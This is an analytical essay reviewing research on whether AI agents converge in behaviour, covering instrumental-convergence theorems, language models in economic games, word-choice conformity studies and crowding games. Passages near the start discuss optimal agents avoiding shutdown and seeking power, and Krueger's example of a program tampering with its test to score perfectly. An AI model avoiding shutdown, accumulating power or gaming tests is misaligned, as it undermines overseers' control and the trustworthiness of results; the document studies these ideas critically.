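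When an agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time, only the states where it can end up matter, which makes the symmetry easier to satisfy. Shutdown usually counts as one state with no exit, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions if the agent has several other states it can stay in. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

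Turner and colleagues prove their results only for optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, but they expect their main conclusions to generalise. A later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), aims to extend the theory to policies that agents learn.

Thorstad objects that the count depends on how we divide up the world. The shutdown state could be replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. With enough of these states, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. If that is true of real agents, their designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If real agents would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. Measured agreement had the same weakness when we listed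 a motorway's two lanes as separate actions.

Thorstad also points out that real goals do not come from shuffling rewards at random. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her was not almost as likely to have the opposite preference. Developers likewise try to choose good goals, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. The 82% in the example above therefore applies only to agents with unrelated goals. Agents whose developers want similar things could agree more often.

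### What random desires favour

Gallow also starts with random desires but lets the agent care about how it reaches an outcome. For instance, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π may not want to stop to gather resources. In a one-off choice between two actions, random desires are then equally likely to favour either one.

When an agent with random desires has three actions to choose from, each has at least a 25% chance of being the best, so none can have more than a 50% chance. Two such agents with independent desires would therefore choose the same action at most 37.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% if they chose evenly at random. Instrumental convergence adds very little agreement here.

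Gallow does find that, other things being equal, agents with random desires lean towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping their present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. The last tendency matches the result at the fork. But Gallow finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources, technology or better thinking.

An option that leaves an agent more choices later can also risk killing it. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which offers the same choice again if the agent survives. Most possible plans begin with Russian roulette, so an agent with randomly chosen desires will probably play it.

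The claim that agents tend to keep their goals is also disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Their reason is roughly that an agent that has dropped a goal no longer wants to achieve it, so it is not failing to pursue something it wants.

Both formal approaches support the idea that keeping options open can serve many goals, but they give much less support to the idea that all capable agents will gather resources.

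### Wanting the same thing can cause conflict

Even if agents share a subgoal such as acquiring resources, they may take different actions to achieve it. A fishing company might buy boats while a software company hires programmers. Both are acquiring resources, but their actions are alike only when described very broadly.

Shared subgoals can also set agents against each other. Suppose two companies divide 100 plots of land, and each wants as many as possible. Every plot that one gains is a plot the other loses, so their holdings have a correlation of −1. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, though they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers other agents.

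How far such a conflict goes depends on the agents' other goals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to countries, which may seek power without destroying every competitor, partly because they may care at least a little about people in other countries.

Agents can share a resource more easily when one agent's use leaves just as much for the others. *The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds*, a forum post, suggests that groups of agents with different but compatible goals will cooperate on subgoals that help all of them. As the group becomes more diverse, fewer subgoals help everyone, and those that do are more general. Such a group might prefer administrator access to a shared computer system, which everyone can use, over money, which they would have to divide.

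### Whether capability changes what agents pursue

So far, r has stayed fixed as agents improve, but greater capability might also change what they pursue. Krueger's *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019) discusses the idea that AI systems become more "rational" as they become more capable, meaning they increasingly choose actions for their consequences.

Krueger's example is a program that learns to label images as accurately as possible. Some images are ambiguous, so better labelling alone cannot reach 100%. The program could reach it by tampering with the test so that every image belonged to one category. Ordinary learning programs do not do this, even when they have the opportunity. A strong version of the thesis predicts that they would start tampering given enough capacity and training pressure.

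Krueger suspects this strong version is wrong. An imperfectly rational agent may try to become more rational, but there may be a limit it cannot cross by improving itself, just as repeatedly adding one gives ever larger whole numbers but never reaches infinity. Developers can also build in limits, for example by making a system care only about the near future. Krueger thinks current methods make systems more intelligent as they scale, but not necessarily more rational.

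On the other hand, agents that choose actions by their consequences may outcompete the rest, and the simplest way for a network to solve a very complex task may be to develop an internal goal-seeking process. Agents can also get around built-in limits. A commenter on the post quotes OpenAI researchers who believed that a simulated robot with no memory sometimes stored information in the position of its arms.

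If the thesis is true, it removes one doubt about the optimality argument, which is that language models may not have stable objectives to optimise. But those objectives could still differ between models, because two perfectly rational systems can have different goals.

Changes in r could strengthen or cancel the effect of falling noise. If r rose from 0.3 to 0.6 while the noise fell from 2 to 0.5, the correlation between two agents would rise from 0.06 to 0.48. If r instead fell from 0.9 to 0.2 with the same drop in noise, the correlation would go from 0.18 to 0.16, so the agents would behave no more alike than before, even though they had become much more skilled.

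### Twenty-five language models in 38 games

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested how much models differ in games that call for different kinds of behaviour. The study collected 826,990 decisions from 25 models, built by seven developers, in 38 standard economics games, including auctions, bargaining and tests of trust.

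Most games lasted ten rounds. Each prompt gave the rules, the number of rounds and everything that had happened so far, and labeled the options with meaningless letters. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, copies of themselves and simple fixed strategies, with five repeats of each pairing. Nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies, once each. One fixed strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move.

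The best-known cooperation game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 points and the other gets nothing.

The table shows how much the models' average scores varied. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Measure | Lowest model | Highest model | Coefficient of variation |
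|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination (share of rounds in which the players' choices matched) | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Strategic depth (reasoning about what others will do) | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Cooperation (share of rounds in which the model cooperated) | 0.015 | 0.715 | about 0.5 |

The 0.5 figure for cooperation is calculated from the averages Affonso published for each model. It is a fairer comparison than the study's headline 48-fold difference, which depends heavily on GPT-5 Nano, a model that almost never cooperated. Without it, the difference would be about 11-fold. Competitiveness scores also fell in a narrow range, from 0.28 to 0.38, while scores on a trust index ranged from 0.03 to 0.66.

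The models faced different opponents, which exaggerates some of the gaps. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the cheaper models, cooperated 40% of the time, compared with 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. But in the rounds Affonso analysed to see how models responded to their opponent's last move, Haiku's opponent had just defected half the time, compared with 28% for Opus. If Haiku had faced the same mix of moves as Opus and responded as it usually did to each, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time. The difference in opponents may therefore explain about a third of the gap.

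It cannot explain the most extreme difference. When an opponent had just cooperated, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2%.

The evidence that a model's developer generally predicts how much it cooperates is weak, although Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor. Anthropic's four frontier models all had cooperation rates between 69% and 71.5%, but OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 54% and Google's from 8% to 57%. Based on the published averages, the developer accounts for about 40% of the variance among models. Sorting the models at random into groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average.

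Cooperation also moved in opposite directions across generations of two model series. In OpenAI's Mini series, it fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 39% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% for GPT-5 Mini. In Google's Flash series, it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 29% for Gemini 2.5 and 57% for Gemini 3. All six models belonged to the group that played each other, so differences in opponents are less likely to explain the opposite trends.

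### What the games can and cannot show

In Affonso's study, "convergence" means that models had similar average scores at one time, which does not show that models become more alike as they improve. Cheap and expensive models scored similarly on coordination, competition and strategic depth, even though the most expensive cost about 30 times as much per game as the cheapest. On cooperation, scores varied as much among the nine frontier models as among the other sixteen, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points in each group.

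Models with similar averages can still take different actions. In matching pennies, one of the games, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The best strategy is to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability, so two perfect players would have identical averages but agree only half the time. Affonso also compared how often models chose each option and found larger differences in cooperative games than in competitive ones, but this comparison doesn't show whether they made the same choice in the same round.

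There are other reasons to be cautious about the study's results. The trial counts given for its two parts add up to about 57,900, but the dataset has 51,906, and unreadable responses, at less than 1%, are too few to explain the gap. The estimates for frontier models are less precise because there was only one game per pairing. The cooperation score combines ten games, including one about avoiding a crowded bar, where staying away is not obviously cooperative.

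### One right answer, or one for each set of values

Some games have a best action that nearly any player would accept. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who cares only about getting a good deal should bid what the item is worth to them, whatever others bid. If two agents value the item equally, r is 1, and better reasoning should make their bids more alike.

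In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cares only about its own points also has one best action, which is to defect. But suppose a player values each of the other's points at a fraction w of one of its own. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better when w is above two-thirds. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so cooperating is better when w is above a quarter. Even if both reason perfectly, a player with w = 0 should always defect and one with w = 0.8 should always cooperate.

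With more rounds to come, even a selfish player may have reason to cooperate, because an opponent might reward it later. In the last round, that reason disappears. Affonso measured cooperation round by round across the ten-round cooperation games, and two frontier models that faced the same kinds of opponents show the effect clearly:

| Model | Cooperation in round 9 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
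| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 0% |

One interpretation is that Gemini cooperated to get more points later, while Opus treated cooperation as worthwhile in itself. If so, the two models acted similarly while cooperation served both goals and differently once it didn't, as we would expect from agents that share intermediate steps but have different final goals. However, Affonso notes that Opus may not have reasoned about the game ending soon. In that case, a model that reasoned better might defect too, and the difference would shrink as models became more capable.

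Giving both models explicit goals would help separate these explanations. If Opus were clearly told to maximise only its own points and still cooperated in the last round, the cause would more likely be poor reasoning or a refusal to follow the instruction than a difference in assigned goals. Affonso planned tests with different goals in the prompt but did not run them at scale.

Those tests matter because the people who deploy agents usually give them goals. If two companies tell different models to maximise profit, r may be close to 1, whatever the models would have done without instructions. Giving the same model different goals can push r well below 1. The models' own tendencies matter most where instructions leave a choice open, such as how much profit to give up to treat a supplier fairly.

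## How shared and separate data affect similarity

Agents with the same goal may still act differently because they have learned from different data. Two shops that both want to maximise profit could set different prices if one has sales records from a seaside town and the other from a city. But if both agents are trying to learn the same thing, more data makes their estimates more similar, even if they never see the same observation.

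### Two agents learning the same number

Suppose two agents estimate the same quantity, such as demand for a new product. Before seeing any data, both expect it to come from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Each agent then makes n private observations, which equal the true quantity plus independent noise with variance 1. The best estimate is the average of the agent's observations, pulled towards zero:

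estimate = n/(n + 1) × average observation

The average equals the true quantity plus a sampling error with variance 1/n. Only the true quantity is common to both agents, so over many such quantities

correlation of estimates = 1/(1 + 1/n) = n/(n + 1)

This is the earlier signal-and-noise formula with a noise variance of 1/n. The correlation is 0.5 when each agent has one observation, 0.9 when each has nine, and 0.99 when each has 99.

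Suppose the agents share a fraction q of their observations. Each shared observation adds the same noise to both averages, so the correlation between their sampling errors is q for any n. The correlation between their estimates rises to (n + q)/(n + 1).

| Observations per agent | Typical sampling error | Correlation of estimates, none shared | Correlation of estimates, half shared | Correlation of sampling errors, half shared |
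|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.5 |

When agents have plenty of data, sharing it hardly affects how similar their estimates are, but it still determines how similar their sampling errors are. More data makes those errors smaller without making them independent, which limits the gain from consulting several agents. If each agent has 100 observations and all of them share the same 50, averaging their estimates can reduce the typical sampling error from 0.10 to only about 0.07, however many agents there are. If they shared no observations, the error of the average would approach zero as the number of agents grew.

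A shared starting assumption also makes the agents' errors correlated. It pulls both estimates towards zero, so both agents tend to underestimate a large quantity. With this effect included, the correlation between their total errors is (nq + 1)/(n + 1), as if the starting assumption were one extra shared observation. With no shared data, the correlation falls from 0.5 when each agent has one observation to 0.1 when each has nine.

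Separately collected data can share a flaw. For example, two companies could collect entirely different web pages and still teach their models the same popular misconception. Collecting more data makes such a flaw a larger share of the agents' remaining errors, as better optimisation does.

### When opinions merge

The agents in that example started with the same assumption, but in 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about agents that start with different assumptions and see the same data. In *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, Vovk (2007) traces the idea back at least to 1937 and describes their theorem as apparently the first general mathematical result.

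Let P and Q be the probabilities that two agents assign to events in an endless stream of observations. After both have seen the first n observations, let dₙ be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event. The theorem shows that if Q gives zero probability to every event that P does, then dₙ approaches zero with probability 1 according to Q. If the two agents rule out exactly the same events, both can be certain that their forecasts will merge.

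QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* illustrates this with two agents watching the same coin. At first, one gives heads a probability of 11% and the other 89%. After n flips with k heads, their forecasts for the next flip are (k + 1)/(n + 9) and (k + 8)/(n + 9). The gap is 7/(n + 9), which is just over one percentage point after 600 flips.

Agents take longer to agree about the entire future. In a simulation with a coin that landed heads 65% of the time, dₙ was still 0.23 after 600 flips. Very small differences in the agents' beliefs about the coin can lead them to assign very different probabilities to some events, such as heads making up more than 64.5% of all later flips.

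*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) describes the condition on the agents' starting beliefs, or *priors*, as essentially necessary for merging. For example, if one agent is certain that the coin lands heads 30% of the time and the other is certain that it lands heads 75% of the time, no number of flips will change either forecast. The condition is also demanding, since Miller and Sanchirico find in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* that failure to merge is typical across all possible priors.

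Language models trained by similar methods probably start with more compatible assumptions than two priors picked at random. But the theorem is about ideal reasoners that update their probabilities exactly, so it is only a rough guide for trained networks.

Even agents with compatible priors can keep disagreeing if they are answering different questions. The two shops in the opening example each learn about their own town, so more data brings the correlation between their estimates closer to the correlation between demand in the two towns, whether that is high or low.

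The theorem also covers only forecasts of the data, but agents often care about something that the data reveals indirectly. An agent can learn an underlying quantity only if different values of it produce different patterns in the data, which *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) calls identifiability. Suppose two analysts see that 60% of a product's reviews are positive. The first thinks this rate is three times as likely for a good product as for a bad one. The second suspects that the seller pays for reviews, and thinks the reverse. If both started out thinking the product was 50% likely to be good, the first now puts that probability at 75% and the second at 25%. Further reviews at the same rate won't bring their estimates closer, because they already agree about the rate and disagree only about what it means.

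Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, prove that even a vanishingly small doubt about how to interpret the data can cause lasting disagreement. Whether it does depends on the form of the doubt. In their main example, the agents still end up agreeing if they consider large surprises as rare as a bell curve implies, but not if they consider them much more likely. Even agents who end up disagreeing can hold similar beliefs for a long time first.

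Private information can also keep agents' estimates different if the quantity they are estimating keeps changing. In the demand example, private observations were enough to make the estimates converge because demand stayed fixed. If demand instead takes a new, unrelated value every day and each agent gets one private observation each morning, the correlation between their estimates remains 0.5 even after ten years.

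Slower change has a milder effect. If demand takes a new value after every nine observations, the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and then drops back to 0.5. It never exceeds 0.9 because old data doesn't help the agents estimate the new value.

### Questions with no best answer

On most tasks, skill and shared data can each lead agents to choose the same action. Questions with many equally good answers help distinguish these causes, because skill gives agents no reason to choose the same answer.

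*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) put 96 such requests to language models. Ninety-five were for an example of a category, such as "Name a tree", and the other was simply for a word. The study asked each model to answer each request eight times, with one word each time. The first version, in July 2026, covered 44 models and 31 requests, and the October version covers 105 models.

"Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, "hammer" 95% for tools and "rose" 92% for flowers. Two randomly picked tree answers would therefore match at least 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). When the models could pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 of the 96 cases, one answer made up at least 80% of the total.

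People agree with each other much less than the models do. Parikh compared the models with records of people's first answers in 20 categories. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69% of the models' answers but only 36% of people's. The comparison isn't exact, because the people were American students from about 2004 listing as many examples as they could. Countries were one exception, with 66% of the students choosing the United States, an answer the models almost never gave.

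Some answers to these questions may be better than others. Someone who asks for a tree may want a typical one, which would make "oak" better than "hornbeam". That explanation is less plausible for "serendipity", which ranked 113th by frequency in ordinary text among the 122 words that models gave in response to the same request.

The models were also not simply repeating common words. If they had chosen among the observed answers in proportion to each word's frequency, the top answer would have made up 12% of the total on average, but it actually made up 63%. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it accounted for only 4 of the 828 vegetables named.

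Asking for something unusual mostly moved the models to a different shared answer. When Parikh asked the original 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were "durian" and 34% were "rambutan". This is correlated behaviour as well as agreement, because the models' answers changed in the same way when the request did.

### Do newer models conform more?

Parikh measured each model's conformity by how surprising its answers were, given the other models' answers. An answer that other models give with probability p scores −log₂(p) bits, so one that makes up half of their answers scores 1 bit and one that makes up 1/32 scores 5 bits. A small adjustment keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer. Average scores ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conformist model, to 5.30 bits for Phi-4, a small model.

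Among 58 models from six major series, newer models tended to give less surprising answers. The rank correlation between release order and how surprising the answers were was −0.27, and a trend this strong would arise by chance about 4% of the time. But this comparison mixed small, cheap models with large ones. When Parikh compared models only with others in a similar size tier, the correlation weakened to −0.12, which could easily be chance (p = 0.42).

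The GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen series became more conformist, while DeepSeek's scores went up and down. Claude models followed the trend at first, falling from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5. Some later Claude models moved away from the common answers, including Fable 5 (1.76) and Sonnet 5.5 (1.98), but Sonnet 5 (1.19) and Opus 5.5 (1.35) stayed low. Without Claude, the correlation within size tiers would be −0.40, but Parikh decided to leave Claude out only after seeing the results.

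The census gives strong evidence that models agree when no answer is clearly best. Its evidence that they agree more as they improve is weak, partly because release order is only a rough measure of capability.

Letting models reason before answering had a clearer effect. Of 25 models that can answer with or without a reasoning step, 22 were more conformist with it, and their average score fell from 2.10 to 1.54. Reasoning helps with hard problems, but these questions required little of it.

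### Where the common answers come from

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a *base model*, and then train it further to be a useful assistant. Parikh tested versions of an open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, from each stage:

| Stage | Average surprise (bits) | Share of answers matching the most common one |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.88 | 23% |
| After training on example answers | 2.44 | 54% |
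| After training on preferences between answers | 2.18 | 58% |
| After reinforcement learning | 2.15 | 57% |

The biggest change came from training on example answers. Reinforcement learning made almost no difference here, though it can sharply narrow a model's choices in mathematics. Part of the change from example answers came from base models learning to answer questions at all, so their output before that training exaggerates how varied their preferences are.

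A further test avoided that problem by directly measuring the probabilities the models assigned to answers. Among about six popular answers per category, the base models already ranked the most common one first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Much of the shared preference therefore seems to come from the original training text, and later training makes models choose the preferred answers more consistently.

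"Serendipity" may have had a different origin. The OLMo base model never produced the word in 199 attempts, but after the model was trained on examples, the word made up 14% of its answers. Some of those examples were written by a model and included an imaginary random-word tool that returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. If many developers train on model-written examples like these, one model's habits could spread to others. But Parikh found only a correlation and has not yet tested whether removing the examples removes the habit.

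Later training can also make a model less conformist. DeepSeek built V3-0324 and V3.2 from the same base model, but V3.2 had further training and a new reinforcement learning method. V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits and V3.2 scored 3.23. Most of this gap came from V3.2 choosing more randomly, and a smaller part came from a change in which answers it preferred. When Parikh asked for each model's single most likely answer, the scores were 1.48 and 2.03.

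### How similar are longer answers?

Although one-word answers are easy to compare, people usually want longer ones. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests, generating 50 responses per model to each request.

The researchers compared responses using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. A similarity of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. Responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. In the researchers' best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the responses appeared to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

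Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (September 2026) challenged both this description and the baseline for the similarity scores in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the responses, weavers in 13.6%, and many other comparisons less often. Some responses made more than one comparison. In responses from 43 of the original study's models, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

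This disproves the two-group description, but the models were still very alike, since most used the same metaphor. However, time was an unusually favourable example of this similarity, because it was among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline that Jiang and colleagues used for their scores, which was the similarity between responses to different requests, only about 0.11. Two responses to the same request share a subject and often a format, even if they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, a level that the original study had treated as a sign of convergence.

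A difference remained after this correction. In one of the original study's tests, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, which is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* now describes its comparison across requests only as a reference for the scale of the scores.

Neither study shows whether models are more alike than people on these tasks. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, so they might often choose the same metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried collecting human responses online, but suspected that language models had written most of them. Parikh's census offers stronger evidence on this point because it includes a human comparison and counts exact matches.

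The wording of the request also matters. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid what other models would say, the share of classifiable responses that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4, an increase that could be due to chance.

### Similar overall scores, different strengths

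If shared data and methods made models alike in every respect, they would be good and bad at the same things. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, November 2026) tested this with ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The ratings ran from March 2024 to September 2026 and covered eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

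Models' overall performance converged between July 2024 and September 2026. The rating gap between the first-ranked and tenth-ranked models shrank by 53%, and the gap between the first-ranked and fiftieth-ranked models shrank by 66%.

Raman and colleagues measured each developer's relative strengths by taking its best model's rating in each category and subtracting the effects of the developer's overall level and the category's difficulty. A positive remainder means the developer is better in that category than its overall level would predict. In 29 of 104 developer-category combinations, the remainder had the same sign in every quarter. Cohere, for example, was consistently stronger than expected in creative writing. If the signs were independent coin tosses over 11 quarters, we would expect about 0.1 such combinations. Successive quarters are not independent, because a developer's best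 model can stay the same, but 29 is still far too many to be due to chance.

On average, the developers' patterns of strengths were about as similar as if they had been assigned at random. But Google's and Meta's models belonged to one group, which was relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and relatively weak in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's belonged to another.

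Competition may be reducing these differences. For every additional ten points a developer trailed the leader in a category, its next models improved by about 4.8 points more. The developers' overall specialisation rose and then fell.

Raman and colleagues also built a model of developers competing for the highest win rate. If all developers can turn investment into skills equally well, one stable outcome is that they all develop the same strengths. If each has an advantage in a different skill, they can stay different. In one example with two developers and two skills, each developer is four times as effective at improving a different skill and invests only in that one. Exclusive data could give a developer such an advantage. But in another example, two developers with very different methods reach almost identical skill profiles.

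Models with different strengths can still choose the same action most of the time. Their ratings may differ because of the cases where they act differently, or because one model explains its answers better. In Parikh's census, the 87 models from major developers were at least as concentrated on the common answers as the full set, even though these developers have different strengths.

Spreading usage across developers offers some protection against monoculture in the narrow sense of everyone relying on one model. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, the effective number of developers in use grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. However, OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use, and using models from different developers adds little variety on questions where nearly all the models give the same answer.

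## When the best action depends on what other agents do

The optimality argument assumes that one agent's choice doesn't affect how good the other agents' options are. Crowding violates that assumption, because a fast road stops being fast when everyone takes it. Other actions get better as more agents take them, such as driving on a particular side of the road.

### When it pays to differ

The *minority game* is a simple model of crowding. An odd number of agents each pick one of two sides at the same time, and those on the less crowded side win. With three agents, an agent alone on its side wins, and nobody wins if all three pick the same side.

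Suppose each of the three agents tosses a fair coin. All three coins match in two of the eight possible outcomes, so someone wins three times in four. Suppose instead that they all follow the same deterministic rule, such as picking the side that fewer agents chose last time. They see the same history, so they always make the same choice and nobody wins. A cleverer deterministic rule would do no better, as long as all three used it.

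A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. One equilibrium of this game has two agents on one side and the third on the other. Neither of the two losers can gain by switching sides, because it would then be paired with the winner. But if the agents are identical, nothing determines which of them should be alone.

The agents can avoid this problem by choosing at random. Suppose two of the agents each pick side A with probability p. The third wins by picking A if both of them pick B, which has probability (1 − p)², and wins by picking B with probability p². If p is 0.6, picking B wins 36% of the time and picking A only 16%, so a good optimiser would always pick B. If all three reasoned this way, they would all pick B and lose. The two sides are equally good only when p is one half, so tossing a fair coin is an equilibrium. Game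 theorists call this a *mixed equilibrium* because the players mix their actions at random.

At this equilibrium, both actions have the same value, so both stay in the near-optimal set however small the tolerance. Two agents choose the same action half the time, and their choices are uncorrelated. Skilled agents move away from crowded options until the options they use are about equally good, so the set of good actions need not shrink as agents improve.

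The randomness also has to be private. If all three agents used the same sequence of random numbers, each would look unpredictable on its own and have the highest possible policy entropy, but they would always choose the same side.

### Larger models and overload

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested language models in a similar game. Groups of three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to request one unit of a resource that could supply only one or two units at a time. Requesting was the better choice if the resource could meet all the requests; otherwise, holding back was better. With three agents and one unit, this is the three-agent minority game.

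Groups of larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller models. The study's baseline was a group of independent agents that each request the resource with probability equal to its capacity divided by the number of agents. Three such agents sharing one unit of capacity would overload it in 26% of rounds.

That baseline is hard to meet for agents told to maximise their own payoff. If the other two agents each make a request one time in three, requesting wins 44% of the time and holding back only 11%, so a self-interested agent should request more often. At the mixed equilibrium, overloads occur in 50% of rounds with three agents and one unit, and in about 57% with four agents and two units. The smaller models caused overloads at close to these rates, and the larger models clearly did so more often. However, other settings differed between the two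 sets of runs, so model size may not be the cause.

### What a better model is worth when rivals have it too

Chong and colleagues studied groups that mix a stronger "frontier" model with a weaker one. In their theory, the weaker agents lean slightly towards one side, picking it with probability ½ + ε. Each frontier agent picks the other side with probability q. While frontier agents are rare, the side they favour is usually the less crowded one. As their share of the group grows, they start to crowd it themselves. In a large group, their advantage disappears at a share of

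f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

With ε = 0.1, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the threshold from 25% to 20%, so a model that detects the lean more reliably loses its advantage sooner.

Chong and colleagues derived two possible outcomes beyond the threshold. If the frontier agents herd, meaning they all keep following the same rule, they do worse than the weaker agents. If they instead spread out and share the winning side, they keep an advantage, but it shrinks.

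They then ran a pilot with 11 agents, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the frontier model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the weaker one. Agents saw which side had won each of the last three rounds, and earned 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. The table shows the frontier agents' average payoff per round minus the weaker agents'.

| Frontier agents (out of 11) | Measured | Predicted if they herd | Predicted if they share |
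|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

The results fit herding much better than sharing. When all 11 agents used the frontier model, they lost an average of 0.40 points per round, compared with 0.26 when all used the weaker one. If all 11 chose by coin toss, they would lose about 0.25.

The pilot tested only one pair of models and one prompt, with one to three runs for each combination of settings. The advantage of a single frontier agent had a standard error of 0.13, so it could easily be due to chance.

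The reversal also doesn't show that the frontier agents were taking the other agents' behavior into account. Six agents that move together are a majority of 11 whichever side they pick, and a shared rule that ignored the weaker agents would have given almost the same result (−0.28). The pilot is therefore better evidence that copies of a model herd than that greater capability makes them herd. Chong and colleagues note that a group of agents sharing a mid-range model might lose just as much.

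They also tried giving every agent a private random number each round. In theory, this helps only if agents rely more on chance as the frontier model spreads. With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, if frontier agents make up half of a large group, they would have to replace their choice with a coin toss at least two-thirds of the time. If they make up 80% of the group, they would have to do so more than 90% of the time.

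In the pilot, the random numbers reduced the correlation between frontier agents from 0.24 to 0.01 in groups of two and from 0.25 to 0.09 in groups of six, but barely changed it in groups of three. They did not restore a clear advantage at any of these group sizes. The agents seem to have made little use of the numbers. The simplest rule was to pick side A when the number was below one half, and their choices matched it only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

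### Mixing models when places are scarce

Using different models instead of copies of one model may reduce herding, but Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that the effect depends on how scarce the resource is. Seven agents competed for between one and six places. They ran very small language models, with 124 to 410 million parameters, which forecast the next round's demand from recent demand. A separate program turned each forecast into a probability of requesting a place. In some versions, agents also learned by trial and error whether to follow their forecasts or do the opposite.

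When the resource had three places or fewer, groups of different models overloaded it more often than a baseline group whose members Johnson describes as identical. When it had more places, diversity and learning together brought overloads close to zero.

However, the seven baseline agents decided by independent coin tosses, each requesting a place with probability equal to the number of places divided by seven. They were not copies of a language model making real forecasts. The result under scarcity therefore shows that well-tuned private randomness can beat a mix of models, not that identical models beat different ones. When agents learned by trial and error, the identical agents had the most overloads under scarcity, and mixing models reduced the overloads.

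In the most elaborate version, about three or four agents requested a place on average, even when five or six were available. This made overloads rare when places were plentiful, but it also left places empty, which the overload rate does not count.

That version also let agents join others with similar habits. They usually split into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own. If all members of a group make the same choice and the groups choose independently, the variance of demand is proportional to the sum of the squared group sizes. That sum is 19 for groups of three, three and one (3² + 3² + 1²), compared with 49 for a single group of seven. With two places available, grouping reduced the overload rate by about 12 percentage points. Similarity within small groups can therefore do less harm than similarity across the whole population, although Johnson's program, not the agents,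 supplied the rules for forming groups.

### When an unusual answer is worth more

Crowding also affects people who sell AI output, because two companies with the same slogan or design have to share the customers it attracts. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) models this as a game in which each player produces one item and splits its value with anyone who produces the same one.

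Suppose two players can make item A, worth 3, or item B, worth 2. A player with no competitor would always make A. If both players make A, each gets 1.5, and either could do better by switching to B. If the other player makes A with probability p, the expected payoffs are

A: 3 × (1 − p/2)
B: 1 + p

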